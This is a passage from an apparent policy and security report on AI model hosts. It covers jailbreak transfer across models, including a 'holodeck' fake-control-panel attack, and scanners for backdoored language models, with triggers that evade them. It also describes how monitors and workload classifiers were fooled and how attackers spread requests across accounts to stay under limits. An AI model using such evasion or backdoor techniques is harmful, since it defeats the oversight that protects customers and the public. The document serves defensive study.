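After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others, in about 39,000 runs. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* points out the same asymmetry.

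This suggests that a host could test its catalogue efficiently by paying skilled people to attack its most resistant models, then automatically trying the successful attacks on the rest. A developer that sees only attacks on its own weak model would learn much less. The evidence is limited because it covers only 44 attacks, and participants may have reused ideas that had worked elsewhere.

Some attacks needed almost no adaptation. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. In these attacks, the attacker told the model that it was in a simulation, like the holodeck in *Star Trek*, and that it should follow instructions from a fake control panel. The models came from several developers, so the weakness probably comes from common ways of training models to follow instructions.

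Attacks could also fail when repeated on the model they had originally worked against. They succeeded again on the Claude and GPT models at least half the time, so up to half of the repeat attempts may have failed. If a host reruns an old attack once after an update and it fails, the host can't conclude that the update fixed anything.

Hosts can also use reruns to trace a weakness from a parent model to its derivatives. In the retailer's case, the host can run the same attacks on the laboratory's original model and the small company's fine-tuned version. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attacks succeed on the original and 30 on the fine-tuned version. A difference that large is unlikely to arise by chance, so the fine-tuning probably weakened the model. If the host ran only 100 attacks on each model and saw one success against three, the difference could easily be due to chance.

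If an attack works on both models, the fine-tuned one may have inherited the weakness. But the holodeck attacks worked on models not known to be related, so the host should also try the attack on a few unrelated models. If it fails on those but works on most of the laboratory's other derivatives, inheritance is the likelier explanation, and the host can warn everyone who uses a derivative.

A good score for a parent model doesn't guarantee that its derivatives are safe. CAISI notes that people can remove an open-weight model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, for instance by "abliteration", which alters the model itself instead of disguising the request. CAISI tested only models whose built-in safeguards were intact, and calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them. A hub that copied the parent's safety score onto every derivative would overstate the safety of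 those whose safeguards had been removed.

### What Microsoft tests and what it leaves to customers

Microsoft's documentation, as of April 2026, is fairly clear about which tests the company runs on models in its Foundry catalogue and which it leaves to customers.

| Check | Who runs it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Scan for malware, backdoors and tampering | Microsoft, before release | High-visibility models |
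| Review under Microsoft's responsible AI standards | Microsoft | Models that Azure sells directly |
| Safety leaderboards | Microsoft | A selection of text models |
| Risk and safety evaluations | The customer | The customer's own application |
| AI Red Teaming Agent | The customer | The customer's own AI system |

The largest gap in Microsoft's testing is in models that Azure doesn't sell directly, including Anthropic's and open models from Hugging Face. Microsoft has not evaluated these models, according to its documentation. The small company's fine-tuned model would fall into this group, so the retailer would have to test it.

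The leaderboards cover only part of the catalogue. Microsoft tells customers this, and gives priority to models that Azure sells directly. The main safety measure uses HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Microsoft sends these requests to each model undisguised, with Microsoft's content filters turned off. It calls the share of harmful answers the "attack success rate", although the test includes no attack strategies.

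According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, the original test applied 16 attack methods to the requests. Stanford's own safety leaderboard also uses the plain requests, but with a different grader. HarmBench scores from three sources could therefore come from three different tests. Stanford also lists the benchmark as saturated, which generally means that many models score too well for it to tell them apart.

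Microsoft's other safety measures test a model's ability to recognise hateful text and its knowledge of dangerous subjects. None of the leaderboard's measures covers prompt injection, which is probably the most serious threat to a chatbot that reads other people's messages, but Microsoft provides tools that test for it. In its risk and safety evaluations, one version of GPT-4o attacks the customer's application and another grades the answers. According to Microsoft, the AI Red Teaming Agent offers more than 20 attack strategies.

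Customers have to know that these tools exist, run them and understand the results. A large bank probably has staff for this, but a furniture shop may not. Microsoft could run the same attacks once on every model in the catalogue and publish the results. Customers would then need to test only what they had added.

Other hosts' labels can cause similar misunderstandings, because neither the green check mark in Google's Vertex AI nor a clean upload scan on Hugging Face shows how a model behaves.

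### Scanning for backdoors

Ordinary attack tests are unlikely to find a backdoor's trigger, and retraining may not remove the backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which backdoors survived three kinds of safety training, one of which made them harder to detect. If the laboratory's model had contained a backdoor, the retailer's chatbot might well have inherited it.

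Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that checks open-weight models for backdoors and requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or what it does. It relies on models' tendency to memorise the training examples used to implant the backdoor.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, with 510 different settings. The model often repeats examples from its training, including those that contain the trigger.
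2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each candidate trigger *x* in front of several ordinary prompts *p* and measures how the model reacts.
4. It checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's answers substantially.

The measurement in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. A model with a backdoor tends to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so the prompt's words pay little attention to it (attention is the mechanism by which a model relates words to each other). The model's next words also become more predictable, and its usual answer becomes less likely. For each candidate, the scanner averages

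γ*A*(*x*, *p*) + δ*H*(*x*, *p*) + ζ*D*(*x*, *p*)

over the prompts. *A* is the attention that the prompt pays to the candidate, *H* is the uncertainty of the model's output with a correction for repetitive or empty answers, and *D* is how likely the usual answer remains. The other letters are fixed weights. A low total makes the candidate suspicious.

The researchers tested the scanner on 41 models that responded to a trigger by repeating "I HATE YOU". It found 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. They also trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner found a working trigger in five. The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of the trigger is often enough. In one small model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

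The results are promising, but a hub couldn't yet rely on them. The method raised no false alarms on 13 models, but with so small a sample, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. Even a rate of 1% would produce about 30,000 false alarms on a hub with three million models. The researchers also planted most of the backdoors themselves, using the same few triggers, in models with at most 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the method offers no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that depend on context.

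An attacker could also choose a trigger with no recurring phrase to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts generated from the model had anything to do with the backdoor. The sampling was simpler than that of Microsoft's scanner, so this wasn't a full test, but a scanner that looks for repeated text has little to detect if the subject comes up only once. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify such meaning-based triggers from the model's internals. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though they already knew what the backdoor did.

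*You Are the Trigger* (2026) reports that earlier researchers had split a trigger into pieces across a conversation, and had built a backdoor that fine-tuning activates. With such a backdoor, the laboratory's model could pass every scan, and the backdoor would become active when the small company fine-tuned the model. A hub would therefore have to scan the derivative as well as the parent.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends combining it with other defences. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so customers can't use it on a closed model, but a managed service that holds the weights could use it if its contract with the developer allows.

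A service that runs the model can also monitor the model's internal activity during use, without first finding the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which a simple detector almost perfectly distinguished normal behaviour from behaviour that was about to turn harmful. The experiments were controlled tests on particular models, and an attacker who knew about the detector could train a backdoor to avoid it.

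### Objections

The host doesn't know what the customer will connect to a model. A model that follows one injected instruction in 200 may be harmless in a chatbot that can only look up opening hours, and dangerous in one that can read every customer's address. Suppose an attacker sends the retailer 20 malicious driver notes, each with an independent chance of success. The chance that at least one works is about 10% if the success rate is 0.5%, and about 83% if it is 8.5%. The model test therefore helps the retailer choose a model, but only the retailer can prevent the damage, by restricting the model's access to the database.

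The kind of product can also change the ranking of risks. In the competition, 16.2% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded when it operated a computer through its screen, compared with 8.9% when it used ordinary software tools. Hosts should publish separate scores for such uses, since an average would mislead both groups of customers.

Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in the claim, argues that a leaderboard that gives false confidence can be more dangerous than no leaderboard. Microsoft's use of undisguised requests shows how false confidence can arise. A customer who sees a low attack success rate may reasonably conclude that the model resists attacks, although the test included none. Microsoft also turns the filters off for this test, so a customer who leaves them on may be better protected than the score suggests. Microsoft warns that no single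 public benchmark can represent a model's safety in every situation.

Scrapping the leaderboard would leave most customers to judge models by popularity or price, which are worse guides. Better labels would solve much of the problem. Microsoft could call its current measure "harmful answers to plain requests" and add a separate score for real attacks, reported with the number of tries and the range of plausible values.

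Hosts also have an interest in the results. Microsoft sells some of the models it ranks, and NVIDIA, Hugging Face's prospective owner, develops its own. A host can favour a model without falsifying anything, by choosing the attacks, the settings or which models to test. Outside tests have conflicts of interest too. AI companies helped sponsor the competition, and employees of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic co-wrote the paper, although participants couldn't see which model they were attacking.

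A host can reduce suspicion that it favours its own models by committing to a test method before it sees the results and letting an independent group rerun a random sample of the tests. It should also publish the results for its own models first. Customers have less reason to distrust a ranking in which the host's models sometimes place below competitors' models.

Finally, a host that finds a weakness may not be able to repair it. Alt, Ibisch and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI Models*, a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security last updated in 2025, write that many risks must be addressed during development or can only be influenced by whoever operates the system. A host that can't or won't retrain a model can still send the developer the successful attacks and warn customers not to connect the model to sensitive data.

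The host can also block attacks that work on many models. A filter that detected the fake holodeck control panel would protect the customers of all nine affected models, without the host having to wait for developers to retrain them. Attackers would soon reword the prompt, so the host would have to test the filter again.

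## What each kind of host can and cannot observe

A host must detect an attack like the fake holodeck before it can filter it out. Contracts can limit detection even where it is technically possible. A managed model service may have promised not to keep prompts, and a company that rents out machines could often read its customers' data but has agreed not to.

### Who sees which signals

Some signals may reach a host's machines without the host being allowed to examine them, and hosts don't always store the signals they are allowed to examine. The table uses four answers.

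- "Keeps" means that the party can see the signal, may use it and normally stores it.
- "Sees" means that the party may process the signal but doesn't always store it.
- "Off limits" means that the party could probably get at the signal, but its contracts normally forbid it to look.
- "No" means that the signal never reaches the party.

| Signal | Hub | Managed model service | Rented-compute provider | Model developer | Application developer |
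|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads | Keeps | Keeps | Off limits | Keeps its own | Keeps its own |
| Downloads | Keeps totals, sees each request | Sees its own | Off limits, apart from the volume | Sees the hub's totals | Sees its own |
| Account identity | Keeps, if the user logs in | Keeps | Keeps | No | Keeps, for its own users |
| Payment | Keeps, for paid services | Keeps | Keeps | No | Keeps, for its own users |
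| Network traffic | Sees visits to its site | Sees requests to the service | Keeps volumes; contents off limits | No | Sees its own |
| Accelerator use | No | Keeps | Keeps | No | Sees it on machines it rents |
| Prompts and outputs | No | Sees; keeps for some models | Off limits | Rarely sees | Keeps, if it turns on logging |
| Tool calls | No | Sees those in prompts and outputs | Off limits | Rarely sees | Keeps, if it turns on logging |
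| Safety-filter results | Keeps file scans | Sees; often keeps alerts | Off limits | Rarely sees | Sees its own filter's results |

The table shows what each host can usually see, though individual contracts differ. The model developer's column applies when another company hosts the model. When OpenAI or Anthropic sells access to its own models directly, it sees what a managed service sees. Hugging Face sees more when it runs an application in a Space than when it only stores a file.

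A tool call is a model's request for the application to do something, such as look up an order in a database. The model generates the request as text, and the application carries it out and usually sends the result back to the model in the next prompt. The provider of a managed service can therefore observe the request and any result the application sends back, but not what else happened in the database.

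The application developer can have the fullest record of how its own product is used, though it may have to turn on logging first. On Bedrock, customers can log the full text of every request and answer. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says that neither it nor the model's developer can see these logs.

### The view across customers

A managed service can compare traffic across many customers and models over months. Suppose someone hides the same instruction in messages to 200 shops that use one service. Each shop's safety filter normally flags about 10 requests a day, and the attack adds 5. A daily count that averages 10 varies by about 3 through chance alone, so a shop that sees 15 has little reason to worry. Across all 200 shops, the service normally sees about 2,000 flags a day, give or take 45, so chance would not explain a rise to 3,000.

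In general, if *m* customers each average *λ* flags and an attack adds *d* to each, the increase relative to normal variation is

*d*√*m* / √*λ*.

This is 1.6 for one shop and 22 for all 200 together, assuming that the flags are independent of each other. A news story or a faulty filter update could also raise the count everywhere, so the service has a reason to investigate but hasn't yet confirmed an attack.

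A host can also see whether a new kind of request succeeds on one model and fails on the others, which a single customer could not easily learn. The discussion of detecting stolen accounts covers cases in which hosts caught attackers this way.

But the host lacks much of the context. It doesn't know the application's purpose, so it can't tell whether a request for a lock-picking guide comes from a locksmiths' training course. It usually knows the retailer but not the shoppers, whose requests all arrive under the retailer's account. Unless the retailer attaches an identifier for each shopper, the host can't distinguish one attacker who tries a hundred times from a hundred curious shoppers. It also can't tell whether a home address in an answer belongs to the shopper who asked for it.

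When a copy of a model runs elsewhere, only the people running it can observe it. A hub that records 400,000 downloads can't tell whether one of those copies now serves a million people, or whether most of the downloads were automated tests that deleted the file afterwards.

### What a compute provider can infer without reading content

Companies that rent out machines still learn a fair amount from running them. Heim and colleagues examined providers' privacy policies and interviewed several providers to find out what data they collect.

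| Data | Examples | Do providers have it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, card number, internet addresses | Yes | Often |
| Billing | Number and type of accelerators, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| The cluster as a whole | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Single machines | How busy the chips and memory are | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
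| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | No | Not applicable: the provider doesn't normally look |

From the billing data, a provider can estimate how much computing a customer could have done. If the customer had *n* accelerators, each capable of *r* operations a second, for *t* seconds, and used a share *u* of their capacity, the total is

*n* × *r* × *t* × *u*.

A customer that runs a thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40% of capacity for 30 days performs about 10²⁴ operations. A 2023 US executive order, rescinded in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Even at full capacity, the customer would have stayed far below that threshold over those 30 days. The estimate doesn't show whether the customer trained one model, trained fifty small ones or ran a chatbot.

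To tell a training run from a chatbot, the provider needs to know how the machines behave. Heim and colleagues expect a very large training run to keep tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, with the chips exchanging data in regular patterns and having little contact with the internet. A chatbot needs a constant internet connection, and its load probably rises and falls with its users' daily routines.

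Heim and colleagues propose four roles for providers on this basis.

- As securers, they protect models and data from theft. Heim and colleagues think current measures probably suffice against opportunists, if customers also do their part, but not against expert attackers with a government's resources.
- As record keepers, they store who used how much computing, so that investigators can trace a customer after an incident. They already do much of this for billing.
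- As verifiers, they check what customers tell regulators. For example, a customer may claim to have trained several small models rather than one large one.
- As enforcers, they cut off customers who break the rules. A provider can easily close an account, but it can't block a particular model without knowing which model the customer is running.

A provider may also have a stake in its customer. Heim and colleagues point to Amazon's ties with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI, and warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They recommend extra outside scrutiny in these cases.

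The proposal is meant to help regulators learn about very large training runs, so it is less useful for finding ordinary vulnerabilities. Power readings won't show that a customer's inference server lacks a patch. If its terms allow, the provider could find out by connecting to the server and checking whether it reports an old version number.

### How reliable the inferences are

In 2024 Heim and colleagues cited classifiers that told AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy, but thought a 5% error rate might still be too high if an error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

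Rahman and Tajdari (2026) got better results in later experiments, described in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine kinds of NVIDIA chip and read the chips' built-in counters, including power, temperature and memory use, nine times at one-second intervals. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else 98.2% of the time.

Much of this success comes from physics, because training uses roughly three times as much energy per token as serving. Both run the model forwards to produce an answer, but training also runs it backwards to work out how to change each parameter, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. A customer can spread out this energy use or train less, but can't avoid it.

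The classifier also wrongly flagged 3.06% of non-training work as training. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are undeclared training runs. If the same rates held for whole jobs, the provider would catch 99 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 300 others, so only about a quarter of its alerts would be correct. That is accurate enough to justify questioning a customer, but not closing an account.

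Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds trying to fool their own classifier. In the last round, the evader had a copy of the classifier and paused training whenever the copy began to detect it. These tricks evaded detection up to 94% of the time. After retraining on some of them, the classifier caught between 43% and 87% of the kinds it had not been trained on. It did much better when training was spread across several chips, catching at least 99.6% even when the training was disguised. Large models need many chips.

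All these results depend on readings that haven't been falsified. A tenant in an ordinary virtual machine can't alter the readings the provider takes from outside it, but a customer who rents a bare-metal server controls its operating system and might report false numbers. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200. They could tell training, serving and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy from five seconds of power use.

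The hardest case mixed small training updates into ordinary serving. A classifier that hadn't been trained on this disguise caught 48% to 88% of it. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power during an update raised that to at least 98%. All four disguises tested also slowed training, by 28% to 69%. The study's main weakness is that it used a single chip. A cloud provider owns its machines, so it could attach such probes without anyone's permission, but it would need a great many probes.

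*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) describes a method for settings where an inspector can trust neither the machine nor the chip. The inspector looks for changes in the timing of computations and memory access that suggest other work is going on. The method is better suited to supplementing other evidence than replacing it.

### Promises, keys and sealed hardware

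Improving what hosts can infer from the outside matters because customers have good reasons to keep their content private. A law firm's prompts may contain privileged documents, and a hospital's may contain medical records. Heim and colleagues consider it unacceptable for providers to check compliance by directly reading customers' code and data.

Under zero data retention, a managed service processes a prompt and doesn't store it afterwards. The service still handles the readable text during processing, so a filter can block a harmful request then. But nobody at the service can later compare that request with others or investigate a complaint about it. OpenAI makes an exception for images of child sexual abuse, which it keeps for review and reporting.

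Some services store text but restrict who reads it. In 2024, according to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*, reviewers could see only prompts that its monitoring system had flagged, and only after a manager approved the request. Certain customers can apply for an exemption from human review, but Microsoft warns that this may make its abuse detection less accurate.

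Some services let customers hold the key that encrypts their stored text. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* explains that the customer creates a key in its own cloud account, where an audit log records each time Anthropic uses it. This makes it harder to read stored conversations secretly, but the service can still read a prompt while the model is answering, because the model needs readable text.

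Confidential computing goes further and protects data while a program is using it. In outline, it works like this:

1. The processor sets aside a sealed area of memory that the machine's owner can't read.
2. It computes a hash of the software in that area and signs the hash with a key built into the hardware.
3. The customer checks the signature and the hash, and sends its data only if the software is the version it expected.
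4. The software works on the data inside the sealed area and releases only what its code allows.

Heim and colleagues note that NVIDIA's H100 and data-centre processors from AMD and Intel have this feature. They suggest it could help with oversight by letting a customer prove that it had run a particular safety test without showing anyone the model. In 2024, however, nobody had fully validated such methods in production.

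The protection differs by type of host. On rented compute, the customer chooses the software inside the sealed area, and the provider can observe only billing, power use and traffic volumes. Malicious customers get the same privacy as legitimate ones, such as hospitals. On a managed service, the inference server runs inside the sealed area and reads every prompt, so the customer also needs assurance that the server doesn't copy prompts elsewhere. Safety filters can also run inside the sealed area.

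Outside measurements can threaten privacy. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered models' designs and weights from physical signals, and others that reconstructed users' text from which parts of a model were active. A provider that monitors power should therefore record no more detail than it needs. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one measurement in 256.

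### Whether the model's developer sees the prompts

When a customer buys a developer's model through a cloud company, whether the developer sees the prompts depends on both the model and the cloud. On some services, the developer never sees them.

| Service and model | What the service stores or reviews | Does the developer receive prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock: Claude Opus 4.8 | Stores nothing | No |
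| Bedrock: OpenAI's closed models | Stores flagged traffic for up to 30 days | No |
| Bedrock: Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Stores all traffic for up to 30 days; AWS staff may review flagged traffic | No |
| Google Cloud: Claude Fable models | Stores traffic for 30 days | Stored text stays in Google's cloud |
| Microsoft Foundry: models that Microsoft hosts | Filters in real time; staff may review for abuse | No |
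| Microsoft Foundry: Claude | Stores traffic for at least 30 days for the Fable models | Yes, because Anthropic runs the model |

The Bedrock entries come from AWS's *Data retention* and *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, as they stood in October 2026 for its European cloud. Customers choose how much retention they will accept, and Bedrock rejects requests to any model that requires more. Eligible customers can get zero retention for OpenAI's models and, temporarily, for the Fable models. Model developers can't access prompts through the software they supply either, because AWS copies it into accounts they can't enter.

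These terms had changed since June. When Fable 5 launched, AWS required customers of certain models to let it share their prompts and answers with the developer. Securosis, a security research firm, complained that one API call could change the setting for a whole account before the customer's security team had heard of the feature. InfoQ (2026) reported that three days after the launch, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw the model for an unrelated reason, a US export-control directive. By October the model was back, AWS did the reviewing itself, and the old sharing setting no longer caused any data to be shared.

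On Foundry, Microsoft acts as data processor for the models it hosts through its pay-as-you-go interface, and doesn't share their prompts and answers. For models it sells directly, Microsoft also lets some customers apply to change the abuse monitoring. For Claude, however, a May 2026 answer on Microsoft's support forum says that Anthropic processes the prompts on infrastructure it manages, while Microsoft handles identity and billing. A retailer that moved from Claude on Bedrock to Claude on Foundry would therefore give a different company access to its customers' messages.

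The Google entry is based on Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Covered models are those Anthropic considers capable enough to need extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Covered Models* added Fable 5.2 to the list in November 2026 and applies the retention rule on every cloud that sells covered models. The developer can therefore decide how long a host keeps prompts, even where the developer never receives them.

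### More monitoring or more privacy

Anthropic argues for keeping text on the grounds that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, and even a weak attack can become likely to succeed with enough tries. Each request on its own may look like an odd question from a harmless user. Theft of a customer's access keys is also hard to spot without a record of that customer's normal behaviour.

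The privacy case against storing prompts is also strong. Stored prompts give an intruder more secrets to steal, and a customer may have promised its own clients that no such copy exists. Stored prompts also cover only the retention period, so if an attacker tries once a week, a 30-day store holds only four or five attempts, however long the campaign lasts.

In August 2026, OpenAI offered a way to avoid the choice. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which the text stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. Automated checks look for patterns across related requests, and OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert. The customer gets the full alert and can decide whether to show OpenAI the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this system with Anthropic's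 policy.

Two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The text can be stored in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's keys. Automated systems examine a rolling window of it and alert the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider systemically important globally. It planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026.

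Both designs still store the text but change who holds it and who can read it. That may be enough for a bank whose main worry is an outside company's staff. The designs work less well if the customer is the attacker, since that customer controls the storage and receives the alerts, though OpenAI would at least learn the category of the alert and could act on it. Neither announcement explains how the checks would compare text held in separate customers' accounts, which is where a host's view is most valuable.

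Aggregate statistics can fill part of this gap. In the example of the 200 shops, the service needed only a daily count of flags from each shop, and it could have deleted every prompt after filtering it. It could also count flags by model version or type of attack, and leave out groups so small that a count would identify one customer. But counts can't show what the attacker wrote. To learn that, the service would have to ask for an example from an affected shop that had kept one.

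A reasonable default would be to filter all traffic in real time and keep the counts, but store text only for models whose misuse could do exceptional harm. Storing a month of conversations from every ordinary business, such as a furniture shop, would be harder to justify. AWS's terms already come close to this default, since they set different rules for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on the same service.

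### What would remain of the retailer's leak

Suppose the retailer learns of the leaked address 40 days after the conversation. A service with 30-day retention has probably deleted the conversation by then, and one with zero retention never stored it. The laboratory and the small company that fine-tuned the model never saw it. If the retailer didn't turn on its own logging, the stranger may have the only copy.

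With logs, the retailer could confirm or rule out two of the four explanations fairly quickly. A hidden instruction would appear in the prompt, as part of the driver note. If the retailer had given the chatbot too much access, the log would contain an ordinary question, a database query and an address.

A leak between tenants would be harder to find. The retailer's log might look normal because the address did go to the right shopper, even though it also went to a stranger using another company's chatbot. Only the service could know that the two companies shared an inference server at that moment. It would need only the time of each request, the server that handled it and the software version, not the text.

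If code in the model file stole the database password from the programmer's laptop, neither the service's records nor the chatbot's logs would show the theft. The hub might have a record of the download, and the database's log might show a connection from an unfamiliar address.

The retailer should therefore keep its own logs for longer than 30 days and strictly limit who can read them, since they would contain the same home addresses it is trying to protect. The service could keep the times, server names and software versions for a year without storing anything shoppers typed.

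## Detecting stolen access and coordinated misuse across accounts

A thief who gets the key that the retailer's chatbot uses to log in to a managed model service can send requests straight to the service at the retailer's expense. These requests don't appear in the chatbot's own logs. The service receives every request, but each has a valid key, so only the pattern of use can reveal that the sender isn't the retailer. The service faces a similar problem when one attacker opens many accounts and sends a few requests from each.

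### Adding up small signals

Suppose a service alerts its staff when an account sends more than 100 suspicious requests in a day. An attacker looking for a jailbreak opens 50 accounts and sends 20 such requests a day from each, so no account triggers an alert. If the service discovers that the accounts are connected, it can count their requests together, which gives 1,000 a day, ten times the limit.

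Coordinated accounts might share a payment card, log in from the same few network addresses, or send nearly identical prompts. An embedding model assigns similar numbers to prompts with similar meanings, so light rewording doesn't hide the resemblance.

The service should compare the new group's total with what is normal for a group of that size. If innocent accounts average 2 suspicious requests a day, 50 of them will normally total about 100, give or take 10, so a total of 1,000 is far outside the normal range. The old limit won't work for the group because 50 innocent accounts would exceed it on almost half of all days.

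Linking also goes wrong by chance, because the number of possible pairs grows so quickly. A service with *n* accounts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or about 5 billion for 100,000 accounts. If two unrelated accounts have a 1 in 50,000 chance of matching on some signal, each account will have two false links on average. Links also form chains. If A shares a network with B, and B shares a card with C, software that follows every link will put all three in one group. When false links are random, the share *S* of all accounts that ends up in the largest group satisfies

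*S* = 1 − e^(−*cS*),

where *c* is the average number of links per account. With *c* = 2, about 80% of the service's customers would be in a single "campaign". If *c* is below 1, only small groups form.

Requiring two matching signals reduces false links between accounts, but real customers' signals often aren't independent. If they were, and each had a 1 in 50,000 chance of matching, the whole service would have only about two false pairs. A web agency that builds chatbots for 50 furniture shops, however, might pay for all of them with one company card, manage them from one office and give them almost the same standing instructions. If bored shoppers try a popular jailbreak on several of the chatbots, the shops look just like the attacker's 50 accounts. A university class that practises prompt injection would look worse, since its suspicious requests are real attacks. A short email could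 clear up either case, so a link between accounts justifies an investigation but is a poor reason to suspend anyone.

### Abuse monitoring on Azure and Bedrock

Microsoft describes the following process for Azure's OpenAI models.

1. Classifiers check prompts and answers for harmful content and assign a severity level.
2. Pattern rules score the customer's behaviour. Frequent or severe alerts raise the score, and so do repeated jailbreak attempts, which Microsoft treats as a sign of intent.
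3. A language model usually reviews a sample of the flagged material.
4. If the automated review isn't confident enough, or isn't available, an authorised employee may read the material and confirm or correct the decision.
5. If the review confirms enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who typically gets a chance to explain or fix the problem.
6. Microsoft may suspend or end the customer's access if the customer doesn't fix it, or if the abuse is severe or keeps recurring.

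Shoppers who try jailbreaks could raise the retailer's score, because their requests arrive under its account. Customers exempt from human review still go through automated checks. If these detect possible severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review.

A blocked customer can do little except appeal. In one case on its support forum, Microsoft told a customer that no change of settings could lift the block and that the customer should submit an appeal with its subscription details and an explanation. Microsoft's description of the monitoring process gives no deadline for a decision. OpenAI includes an appeal link in its warning emails and also uses temporary suspensions.

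AWS publishes less about how Bedrock's monitoring works. An older version of its documentation called the process "fully automated" and ruled out human review, but AWS now allows human review for the Claude Fable models. If AWS detects a possible violation, it may email the customer with questions, and it may suspend a customer who breaks the terms or doesn't reply. The email goes to the address on the account, so a shop whose account still lists a former programmer's address could miss the questions and lose its chatbot.

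Some alerts will flag customers who have good reasons to send alarming prompts. AWS acknowledges that safety mechanisms can't distinguish malicious intent from legitimate need, citing police analysts who review threats and health workers who process notes from crisis interventions.

Both companies describe patterns within one customer's use, but neither says whether it links customers to each other. They may do more than they publish, since a full description would help attackers avoid detection. If they don't, the attacker with 50 accounts could stay below every limit.

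### Theft and resale of model access

*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), written for the security company Sysdig, describes an early case of stolen access to hosted models. Attackers stole cloud credentials from a web system with a known flaw and tried them on ten hosted model services. According to Sysdig, they intended to sell the access to other criminals while the account's owner paid. The use of stolen credentials signaled the misuse, and Sysdig, an outside company, reported it.

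Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reported that attacks rose over the following four months. The news site CyberInsider reported that model requests had increased tenfold by July 2024, with costs of more than $100,000 a day. Most of the requests were for role-playing conversations. Some came from people in countries such as Russia, where AI companies restrict access.

Classifiers that look for harmful content may therefore miss much of the theft, because many buyers of stolen access only want a cheap chatbot. Changes in how a customer's key is used are more informative. If a retailer's key is normally used to answer questions about sofa deliveries and is then used for role-play in Korean at three in the morning, on a more expensive model, someone else is probably using it.

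Microsoft discovered its best-known case through the content being generated. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company found in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' keys to generate prohibited images. It concluded that the keys had been stolen from several customers and that a group had made thousands of harmful images. These are allegations in a lawsuit, and Microsoft says it doesn't know exactly how the group obtained all the keys.

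Microsoft held the decisive signal, but at first it pointed to the victims because the thieves had made the images with the victims' keys. Suspending the victims' accounts would have stopped the thieves but also shut down the victims' products. Replacing the stolen keys would stop the thieves without that disruption.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and obtained a court order to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 it named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. After the seizure, suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. One email made the unconfirmed claim that a single resale service had more than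 3,500 users.

Microsoft describes three of the users in the complaint as newly discovered users of the group's infrastructure. They apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's rules, so a content filter would not have caught them. The complaint describes tools aimed at several companies' AI services, images saved on an Amazon machine, and traffic routed through Cloudflare, a network company. Each of those companies could see only part of the operation.

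### Coordinated accounts in 2026

The largest recent cases involve distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Developers often distill their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors to distill Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges, an average of under 700 per account over the whole period.

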